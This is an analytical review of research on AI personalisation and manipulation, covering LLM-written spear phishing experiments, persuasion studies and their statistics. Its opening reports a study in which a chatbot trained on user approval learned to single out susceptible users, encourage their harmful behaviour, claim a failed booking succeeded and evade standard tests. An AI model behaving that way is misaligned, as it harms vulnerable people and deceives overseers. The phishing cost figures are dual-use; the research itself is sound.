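In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the minority's backgrounds did not state that they were gullible.

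The formula for the value of personalisation, V, shows why training can favour targeting susceptible users even when they are only 2% of all users. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of susceptible users approve of the advice and 90% approve of the encouragement. If the chatbot gives everybody sensible advice, its approval rate is 79.0%. If it encourages only the susceptible users, the rate rises to 80.2%. The gain is small, but training on approval rewards it, and approval among the other 98% stays the same.

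That last point holds only if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. With these invented numbers, encouraging ordinary users lowers their approval by 70 percentage points, while encouraging susceptible users raises theirs by 60. Ordinary users are 49 times as common, so the strategy lowers overall approval if the chatbot misjudges more than about 1.7% of them, even if it recognises every susceptible user. A language model wrote the simulated users' backgrounds to imply their susceptibility, so the cues were probably clearer than in real conversations.

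The problem was hard to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings. In one where the chatbot booked travel, the filter stopped it from learning to say that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

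This chatbot had no separate model of human behaviour. Through training, it learned to treat people who showed certain cues differently from everyone else, so it personalised its behaviour to a type of person more than to an individual.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because a successful test would have meant encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, from the same year, in which real people evaluated a model's answers to factual and coding questions. Training on human approval made the model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the concern that such training can teach models to mislead people, but it does not show that a model can pick out the most susceptible people, because the model normally knew nothing about the evaluators.

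### What carries over to ordinary life

The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' main game had advantages that few attackers have. It controlled every reward, saw every choice immediately and had 100 attempts to influence the same person. The player could not leave to compare prices or ask a friend, and had only a few cents at stake. Someone who sends a fraudulent email controls none of the recipient's real rewards and may never get a reply to learn from.

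A platform that people use every day is much closer to the adversary's position. It can decide when to offer a discount or show a popular post, and it records how each person responds. It may not need a model of human choice. Dezfouli and colleagues used one because training the adversary on people would have taken too long and required too many of them, but a service with millions of users can experiment on them directly. However, the platform controls only a small part of what its users find rewarding, whereas the adversary controlled every reward in the game.

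Moving from a choice between two buttons to open conversation is a larger step. The adversary had four possible moves on each trial, and its imitation of a human had to predict a choice between two options. In a conversation, both the attacker and the target can say almost anything. For text, the closest equivalent of the adversary's score is a reward model that rates how persuasive each reply is likely to be. The attacker would also need an imitation that responds realistically to deception, and the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were probably too rational to do so.

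Li and Yin's experiment is probably the easiest to apply in practice. An attacker who could alter the explanations in a hiring or lending system would not need to control anyone's pay or hold a conversation, and might need only a few dozen people's decisions to train a model of human choice. But the attacker would first have to get into the system, and its users may be more experienced than paid volunteers.

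In these experiments with real people, no attacker had a profile of the target from outside the task. Pooled data from other people was enough to produce an effect, and the attacks that adapted to individuals used what those people had just done. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting to the player raised the share of target choices from 64% to 70%, so most of the gain over 50% came from a fixed schedule that would be the same for every player. To test whether a profile helps, researchers would have to run the same attack on two groups and give the attacker profiles of only one group.

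## Personalised phishing in field experiments

Phishing experiments come close to such a test. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and researchers can use these campaigns to compare messages written with and without a profile. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) made this comparison with 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university.

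### Four kinds of message

Czybik and colleagues found public information online for 4,010 of the employees' email addresses, or 52%. They could not write personalised messages to the other 3,731 employees, so they randomly assigned each of them one of two generic messages.

From the 4,010, they picked 100 people at random to receive a personal message written by hand. They sorted the rest into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile a language model had written about each person. From each group, they picked 200 people at random and sent them one of the generic messages as a control. That left 3,310 people for the automated personal messages.

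To write an automated message, a program searched the web for the person's email address, condensed the results into a profile and turned the profile into an email. It used small open models that ran on the researchers' own hardware. People only checked the finished messages and removed four that were inappropriate. The hand-written messages came from a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

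GPT-4o wrote one of the two generic messages, an invitation to a staff survey about the university's internal communications. People wrote the other, which asked staff to reset their password for a file-sharing service.

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personal, hand-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
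| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The hand-written messages did best by a wide margin, although with only 99 of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%. The researcher worked from the same kind of information as the program, so the program evidently could have used it better. Czybik and colleagues treat the hand-written messages as an upper bound for better models, but there is no obvious reason why models couldn't surpass seven minutes of one person's work. The models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable than those in this experiment.

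### How much of the difference comes from personalisation

The paper's headline claim is that personal messages written by AI almost triple the click rate, with a ratio of 2.74. That ratio also counts hand-written messages, because it divides the click rate of all personal messages, 10.8%, by that of all generic ones, 3.9%. *AI Goes Phishing*, a notice from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives a factor of 2.4 instead. This matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, but in the published paper 2.4 is the ratio of the hand-written click rate to the automated one.

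The published rates also use different denominators. The automated rate of 10.0% is a share of messages sent, while the other three rates are shares of messages delivered. As a share of delivered messages, the automated rate is 10.4%. The comparisons below all use delivered messages.

A more serious problem is that the personal and generic messages mostly went to different people. Everyone who got a personal message had some public information online, but 85% of the delivered generic messages went to people who had none. Among people who got the same two generic messages, 5.9% of those with public information clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). Perhaps some of the people without public information rarely read their university email.

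The control groups allow a fairer comparison because everyone in them had public information too. The ratios in this table follow from the click counts in the paper's appendix.

| Comparison | Personal | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personal and all generic messages, as published | 10.8% | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| Automated personal and all generic messages | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| Automated personal and generic messages, only people with public information | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
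| The same, with only the AI-written generic message | 10.4% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, with only the human-written generic message | 10.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 |

Among comparable people, the automated personal messages got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones. The control groups had only 32 clicks, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5. The advantage over just the AI-written generic message could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

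Even the 1.8 combines the effect of personal details with the effect of the topic. The personal messages were mostly about conferences, collaborations, seminars and administrative matters, whereas the generic ones were about a survey and a password. The same conference invitation sent to everybody might have done better than either. Generic messages vary in how well they work. Two password emails from the university's earlier training campaigns got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The value of personalisation, V, depends on the *best* single message, and two attempts are unlikely to have found it. A cleaner test would send some people a message that the program had written for a colleague, with only the name changed.

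Differences between the groups also affect the results of a smaller experiment at the Politecnico di Milano. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026) found that automated personalised emails got substantially more clicks than a generic one, and that using the correct name and a relevant topic made a difference. But the people who received personalised emails had signed up through a form sent to students on cybersecurity and machine learning courses, while the generic email went to engineering students on a list supplied by the university's IT department.

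### Fewer clicks from people with longer profiles

In Braunschweig, the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a personal message, although one would expect more information about a target to help an attacker.

| Length of profile | Automated personal message | Generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The personalised messages got around twice as many clicks as the generic ones among people with short or medium profiles, but hardly any more among people with long profiles. The click rates for generic messages don't suggest that people with long profiles are more careful in general, though each rate is based on only 10 to 12 clicks.

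To look for an explanation, Czybik and colleagues scored how similar each profile's wording was to its web sources, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 60th percentile was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones. They also measured how much of each profile's wording reappeared in the email, and found a median of 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. They then compared the most frequent words in the profile and the email. The overlap was very low (0.1 or less) for 70% of the emails based on long profiles, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. They conclude that models given more material paraphrased more and drifted off the subject, which made the emails less concrete.

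The measurements are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. Medium profiles were much less similar to their sources than short ones but had almost the same click rates. The second measure is a share of the profile, so a long profile can score lower and still contribute more words. For example, 17% of a 700-word profile is 119 words, while 18% of a 400-word profile is 72. The researchers also collected clicks anonymously, to protect employees from any consequences, and did not test whether the vaguer emails were the ones people ignored.

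Another possibility is that long profiles tend to belong to established academics, who get a lot of invitations to conferences and collaborations, many of them bogus. They might therefore be much better than their colleagues at spotting a fake invitation, but no better at spotting a fake password email.

A longer profile also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Czybik and colleagues noticed that some profiles mixed up people with similar names. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how such errors affect readers. The researchers asked 180 US workers for details of their jobs, had GPT-4o write phishing emails from these details, and asked each worker how they would respond to the emails. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing.

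| Information given to the model | Would click |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| The above, plus name and job title | 36.4% |
| The above, plus responsibilities | 36.3% |
| The above, plus a colleague's first name and a shared project | 43.0% |

The increase in the last row came entirely from emails that mentioned the colleague. GPT-4o mentioned the colleague in 300 of the 358 emails at that level, and the workers said they would click in 47.3% of those. They said the same for only about 12 of the other 58 emails (21%, calculated from the published percentages), a lower rate than when the model knew only the workplace. The extra information therefore seems to have helped only when the model used it to mention someone the reader knew, although the two sets of emails may differ in other ways because the model chose when to mention the colleague.

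Workers mentioned personal details in 329 comments on what made an email more or less convincing. The details made the email more convincing in 220 comments and less convincing in 109, often because they were wrong or vague. One email mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't use them. The workers had supplied the facts themselves, so the model probably introduced many of these mistakes when it made up a story around them. If an attacker started from a web search, the profile would contain errors too.

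### Why volunteers clicked far more often

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher click rates than the Braunschweig study. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and email lists at universities, and randomly divided them into four groups.

| Message | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted from real spam | 12% |
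| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI for each person, then checked by people | 56% |

For the AI-written messages, a program searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. The researchers themselves rated 88% of the profiles as accurate and detailed enough. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. The participants had made the search easier by stating their university and field when they signed up.

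The human experts wrote one message about a research project open to several disciplines and sent it to all 24 people in their group, with each recipient's name added. This message got the same click rate as messages that the AI wrote for each person from a detailed profile. So the experiment found no gain from personalisation beyond a name and a topic that suited people at a university.

The experiment could easily have missed a difference, though. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate of the AI's messages could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. A formatting mistake also turned a long stretch of the experts' message into a link for 11 of the 24 recipients. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the message as intended. This difference may also be due to chance.

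In the study by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of participants who received AI-written messages said afterwards that the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% of those who received messages written by experts. The AI-written messages did not get more clicks, which is a reason to be careful with the explanations people give afterwards.

The 12% is a poor baseline for measuring personalisation because that message, an advertisement for a paid research workshop, used ordinary spam text that the researchers had toned down until email providers accepted it. The rise from 12% to 54%, which the experts achieved with a single message, therefore mainly reflects the difference between crude spam and a well-written, relevant email.

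Even the crude spam in Heiding and colleagues' study got about twice as many clicks as the generic messages sent to employees in Braunschweig about whom there was public information. The setting must explain at least some of the difference. Heiding and colleagues told their volunteers to expect "targeted marketing emails" based on the information they had provided, so the volunteers were expecting emails about their field. The volunteers did not know the study was about phishing. The employees in Braunschweig had regular phishing training, and a week before the first email the university warned them that a test was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious.

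Heiding and colleagues also used stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much this contributed.

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has published a series of comparisons between its AI system and its human experts. The AI was 31% less effective than the experts in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025. These are a vendor's data about its own product, and they don't compare personalised messages with generic ones.

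### What a click costs

The Braunschweig study puts the cost of the 3,310 automated messages at about $150, or 45 cents for each of the 330 clicks. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives $120 for 4,010 messages, or 3 cents per message, which would bring the cost per click down to about 30 cents.

The 100 hand-written messages took 11 hours and 40 minutes and got 24 clicks, so each click took about 29 minutes of work. At the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour, each click cost $16.80. At their estimate of the global average wage, $2.25 an hour, the cost is $1.09, though few people with the necessary skills would work for so little.

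These averages don't show the cost of each additional click. Generic messages cost almost nothing and, judging by the control groups, would have got nearly 180 clicks from the same 3,310 people. The $150 therefore bought roughly 150 extra clicks, at about a dollar each. Writing to everyone by hand would have taken 386 hours and got around 800 clicks, if the quality had held up. At the global average wage, each click beyond the 330 from automated messages would have cost about $1.55.

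Whether any of this is worth paying for depends on how often a click leads to money. Heiding and colleagues write the expected profit from one message as, in essence,

profit = p × q × m − c,

where p is the click rate, q is the share of clicks that bring in money, m is the amount per successful attack and c is the cost of the message. They take m to be $136, from industry estimates. For an automated message, c is about 9 cents, made up of 5 cents of computing and other expenses and a minute of work at the global average wage. Nobody has good data on q, so they borrow three values from ordinary online marketing: 0.6% from real estate, a median of 2.35%, and 7.9% from food and drink.

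They also estimate that building the system would cost $16,120. The table shows how many people an attacker would have to target to recover that cost, first at the click rate from their own experiment and then at the 10% rate from Braunschweig.

| Share of clicks that bring in money (q) | Break-even with 54% clicking | Break-even with 10% clicking |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 people | about 16,000 people |
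| 2.35% | 9,878 people | about 69,000 people |
| 0.6% | 45,860 people | never |

"Never" in the last row means that the expected revenue, about 8 cents a message, is less than the cost. A system as cheap as the one in Braunschweig could still make a small profit per message. The business case depends heavily on whether the click rate comes from warned employees or willing volunteers.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They count half an hour of labour for every message a human expert sends, even though in their experiment the same message went to 24 people. That works out to 75 seconds per person, hardly more than the minute they allow for an automated message. They argue, plausibly, that a single message would not work on a larger and more varied audience, but their experiment did not test this. The savings from AI are clearer when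 a person would otherwise have to research each target separately, which took the researchers about 34 minutes per target.

### What click rates leave out

Click rates cover only messages that arrive, so neither study's rates show how many people a real campaign would reach. In Braunschweig, the university set its spam filter to let the test emails through. This may not have mattered much at first, because the university's security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested them. But the emails came from a small set of invented senders, so once someone had reported a few, the university could have blocked the rest by sender name. Heiding and colleagues got no exemption from filters, but they dropped the spam messages that filters blocked in their pilot tests.

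The warning to the employees in Braunschweig, by contrast, probably lowered click rates. Czybik and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, citing an earlier experiment in which people who had received no warning clicked more often. This is reasonable, but the ratio of the click rate for personal messages to that for generic ones might not be higher without a warning. The generic password email closely resembled ones from the university's previous training, so staff may have been especially well prepared for it. If so, personal messages would have a smaller advantage among people with no training.

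A more basic limitation is that both experiments measured clicks rather than stolen accounts. The links led to information about the study, and nobody had to type a password. Someone who clicks on a password-reset link expects to enter a password, whereas someone who clicks on a conference invitation may only want to read the programme. In Braunschweig, few recipients of automated messages answered a survey about their motives, but those who did rated curiosity highest. Some of the additional clicks on personal messages may therefore be less useful to an attacker than clicks on a fake login request.

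*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis at Utrecht University, measured clicks and completed actions in a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Emails that AI had personalised got more of both than the firm's past generic emails, though this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because other things may have changed in the meantime. Tailoring the email to the organisation led to more completed actions than tailoring it to the individual, possibly because too much personal detail made people suspicious. This second result fits with the success of the experts' single message in Heiding and colleagues' experiment.

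How much extra clicks matter also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who steals a little money from each victim gains from every extra victim, but one who needs only a single way into an organisation may do nearly as well with a generic message. If 5.9% of people click on that message and they decide independently, sending it to 50 people gives a 95% chance of at least one click. With a click rate of 10.4%, the chance is 99.6%.

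Click rates also don't measure how many people report an email. A single report can protect other recipients, because it lets the security team block the sender and warn them. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked credentials and reports as well as clicks. Personalisation might also help attackers by making reports less likely. Among the workers in Francia and colleagues' survey who would not have clicked, 37% said they would report an email that mentioned only their workplace, but 28% said they would report one based on the most detailed information. More of them would have deleted it instead.

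## Whether personal data makes AI arguments more persuasive

Mentioning a real colleague or the right conference can make a phishing email look genuine. It is less obvious how knowing someone's age, job or personality would help an AI change their opinion. Researchers have tested whether it does by having language models argue with and without such information. Some studies found that personal data made the arguments much more persuasive and others found no gain, but they often made different comparisons.

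### A small gain in a very large experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, then rated their agreement again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the position than a control group did.

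The AI received personal data in one of three ways:

1. The researchers added the participant's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
2. They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations that had worked well. About half of these came with the participant's rating and reasons, plus nine other facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
3. They gave the same information to a second model, which chose among possible replies.

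The AI received personal data about a randomly selected subset of participants. Across all three methods, having this data increased the AI's persuasive effect by 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Personal data therefore made an average conversation about 5% more persuasive, a real but small gain, at least for this kind of data and conversation.

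The models without personal data could still ask questions and respond to what people told them, so the 0.43 points only measure the effect of knowing things about people in advance. Adapting during the conversation may have a larger effect. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. But a conversation also has room for more arguments, which could explain some of the difference. Two of the strategies the researchers tried depend heavily on adapting to the person: drawing out someone's views before arguing, and fitting the argument to their moral values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. In a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic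 message.

### What persuades people in general

The second model in the third method is a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues made it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much the participant's opinion changed. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. It could do this with or without personal data.

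The table compares the gain from personal data with the gains from other changes in the same study.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal data | 0.43 |
| Using the reward model with open models | 2.32 |
| Using the reward model with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Asking the model for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
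| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

For open models, the reward model increased persuasion about five times as much as personal data did. The reward model received personal data for about half of the participants, but this can explain little of its advantage, because personal data never added more than a point and so can have contributed at most half a point to the average. The rest came from what the model had learned about how people respond in general.

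With commercial models, the reward model had no effect in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another. The average of 0.63 points is too close to 0.43 to tell which helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may write more consistent replies, so the replies the reward model chooses from differ less.

The reward model had the advantage of being trained on measured changes in opinion, whereas an AI given a profile has to infer which argument would work. Who the person is may also matter little. According to research that Hackenburg and Margetts cite, a persuasive political message tends to sway people in broadly similar ways regardless of demographics.

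Most attackers could not collect 56,283 conversations with measured results. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system would not run on a laptop.

Instructing a model to use facts is much easier than personalizing its arguments, because it requires no data about anyone. It increased the persuasive effect from 8.34 points with the simplest instruction to 10.60 points, while the next-best strategy added 1.37 points. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

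Many of the additional claims were wrong. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

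The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a large version of Llama to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views. However, they were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with an AI.

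### GPT-4 with personal data against people without it

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

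The table shows the odds of agreeing more with the opponent, relative to debates between two people who had no personal data about each other.

| Opponent | Difference in odds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81.2% higher |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 21.9% higher, could be chance |
| Person with personal data | 15.7% lower, could be chance |

The paper also expresses the first result as a percentage. GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent without it in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This does not mean that 64.4% of people changed their minds. Both figures combine the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data.

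Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.7% higher odds with personal data, with a confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = 0.07). The original paper reported a significant difference (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. With only 150 people in each of these two groups, the experiment is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or one as small as Hackenburg and colleagues found.

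*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in work by Lin and colleagues. In three experiments on political persuasion, a chatbot tailored its answers to participants' preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that got untailored answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

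Studies that compare AI with people are sometimes cited in this debate, but they provide little evidence about the effect of personal data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and people were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (p = 0.53), though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalised arguments, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

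In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose between adverts written by AI and by human experts. When both adverts were tailored to a personality trait, people chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. When the adverts instead used general appeals, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity, people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI therefore had an advantage only when the adverts weren't tailored, but these were separate experiments with different adverts, and neither shows whether a tailored advert beats a general one.

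### How a weak generic message can make personalisation look good

The formula for the value of personalisation, V, compares two ideals: sending each person their own best message, and sending everyone the best single message. Researchers don't know what either of those messages is. They compare the personalised messages that an AI happened to write with a generic message that they happened to choose. What they measure is

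measured gain = V − tailoring loss + generic shortfall.

The tailoring loss is how far the AI's personalised messages fall short, on average, of each person's best message. The generic shortfall is how far the chosen generic message falls short of the best generic message.

Suppose that ideal personalised messages would move people by 11 points and the best single message by 10, so that V is 1. If the AI's personalised messages move people by 9.5 points and the researchers' generic message moves them by 8, the researchers will measure a gain of 1.5 points from personalisation. If they had used the best single message instead, they would have measured a loss of 0.5 points. These numbers are invented, but two competent experiments with the same people and the same AI could reach opposite conclusions in this way.

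Weak generic adverts may explain part of the gain from personalisation in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). It reports four studies with 1,788 participants, but only the last compares personalised messages with generic ones. In that study, ChatGPT wrote adverts for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, tailored to each of 297 participants' most extreme personality trait. It also wrote five generic adverts for each product from a one-line request, and each participant saw one of the five at random.

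Participants said how much they would spend but did not have to pay anything. People whose first advert for a trip to Rome was personalised said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people whose first advert was generic (p = 0.037). The difference was $58 when each person's responses to both adverts were compared. For the trainers, there was no significant difference in either comparison.

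Matz and colleagues compared personalised adverts with an average generic advert and did not look for the best generic one. In their published examples, all three personalised adverts for Rome are also longer than the generic one and suggest more ways to spend the weekend. Some of the $117 might come from this extra material rather than the match with the reader's personality.

Personalised phishing emails beat generic ones in Braunschweig but did not beat the experts' single email in Heiding and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because the generic emails in Braunschweig were weak.

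### Arguments written for the wrong person

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether messages written by GPT-4 are more persuasive when they match the reader's profile. Some participants read a message tailored to their own demographic and political profile, some read one tailored to a wrong profile, and some read the most persuasive message GPT-4 could write without a profile. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinions compared with a control group.

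| Issue | Right profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, messages tailored to the right profile did 1.7 points better than those tailored to the wrong one, but 1.4 points worse than those written without a profile. Neither difference was statistically significant overall. On China and NATO, however, the messages written without a profile did significantly better than the correctly tailored ones.

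Comparing messages tailored to the right profile with messages tailored to the wrong one is not enough to show that personalisation helps, because the difference combines the benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. The first three of Matz and colleagues' studies have this limitation. They show, for example, that extraverts prefer an iPhone advert for extraverts to one for introverts, but a generic advert might have pleased both groups.

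GPT-4's messages were also not significantly more persuasive when they were based on nine of a participant's attributes rather than one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put people off. In the formula, this would be a large tailoring loss. They also consider whether the best argument for sanctions might be the same for everyone, in which case V would be close to zero.

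Judging from the published p-value, tailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment could truly be anywhere from about 3.6 points less persuasive to about 0.8 points more persuasive than untailored ones, on average. The result is therefore compatible with the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues later found. Teeny and Matz warned against treating the experiment as proof that AI cannot benefit from personalisation, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*.

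Two later experiments used the same three kinds of message and measured what people did with money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six social media posts from cancer charities and could split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, and others targeted one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity.

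In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts for the wrong group raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalised posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts for the wrong group. The gain from personalisation was statistically significant but was about a quarter of a cent per post.

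The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI personalisation cannot explain why a gain appeared only in the second. The human writers in the first experiment were students trained in behavioural science, while those in the second were members of the public writing for people like themselves, with a chance of a $10 prize. This second group may have known what would appeal to people like them. But Caffier and colleagues found no significant sign that personalisation worked better for human posts than for the AI's, and the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

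Participants' ratings of the AI's posts give less support to the idea that personalisation helps. In the second experiment, the average persuasiveness rating was 4.94 out of 7 for generic posts, 4.93 for correctly personalised ones and 4.55 for those aimed at the wrong group. On these figures, an attacker whose profiles contain mistakes would do better with generic posts. However, the wrong profiles in this study were extreme. For example, a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might see a post written for older, right-wing, religious men. Getting only one fact wrong would probably reduce persuasiveness less.

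### Which data, and for which choice

Most of these experiments used demographic facts, which were also nearly useless in Park and colleagues' digital twins. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to such facts should not help if people care little about them, and that tailoring to personality and moral values is more promising.

There is some evidence that personal data makes AI arguments more persuasive. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched how open to experience they were. But a rating is weaker evidence than a change in opinion or behaviour. In one of Matz and colleagues' studies, people rated matching messages as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more. Similarly, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns AI that adapts to bodily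 signals, describes conversations about charity in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. Matz and colleagues also had people's answers to a 30-item personality questionnaire, whereas an attacker who had to infer personality from posts or likes would have much less accurate estimates.

Detailed information about someone's opinions doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models participants' views on the issue and the reasons for them, in the participants' own words. This information seems more useful in an argument than age or personality, but it added less than a point.

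The type of choice may matter more, since some choices give the AI more to tailor. One person may want nightlife from a weekend in Rome, while another wants museums. Matz and colleagues suggest this as one reason personalisation worked for the trip but not for the trainers. In a political argument, the same strong facts may work best for almost everyone. Salvi and colleagues' results also depended on the topic. GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent on questions where people held weak or moderate opinions, but its advantage was not statistically significant where opinions were strong.

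Yazan and colleagues tested a topic on which nobody had a prior opinion. They told 407 people about a fictional city whose experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. After deciding whether to approve the budget, participants talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. It made the same points to everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and said it was doing so.

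The assistant with a neutral tone and no tailoring changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone reduced this effect, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis alone, but an assistant that combined the two did about as well as the neutral one. People's decisions did not differ detectably between the four assistants. In every group, most of those who had approved the budget then rejected it. The experiment tested a narrow kind of personalisation, because the assistant could not choose different arguments for different people. An accountant may not need a bookkeeping analogy to understand a flood barrier, and may find one odd.

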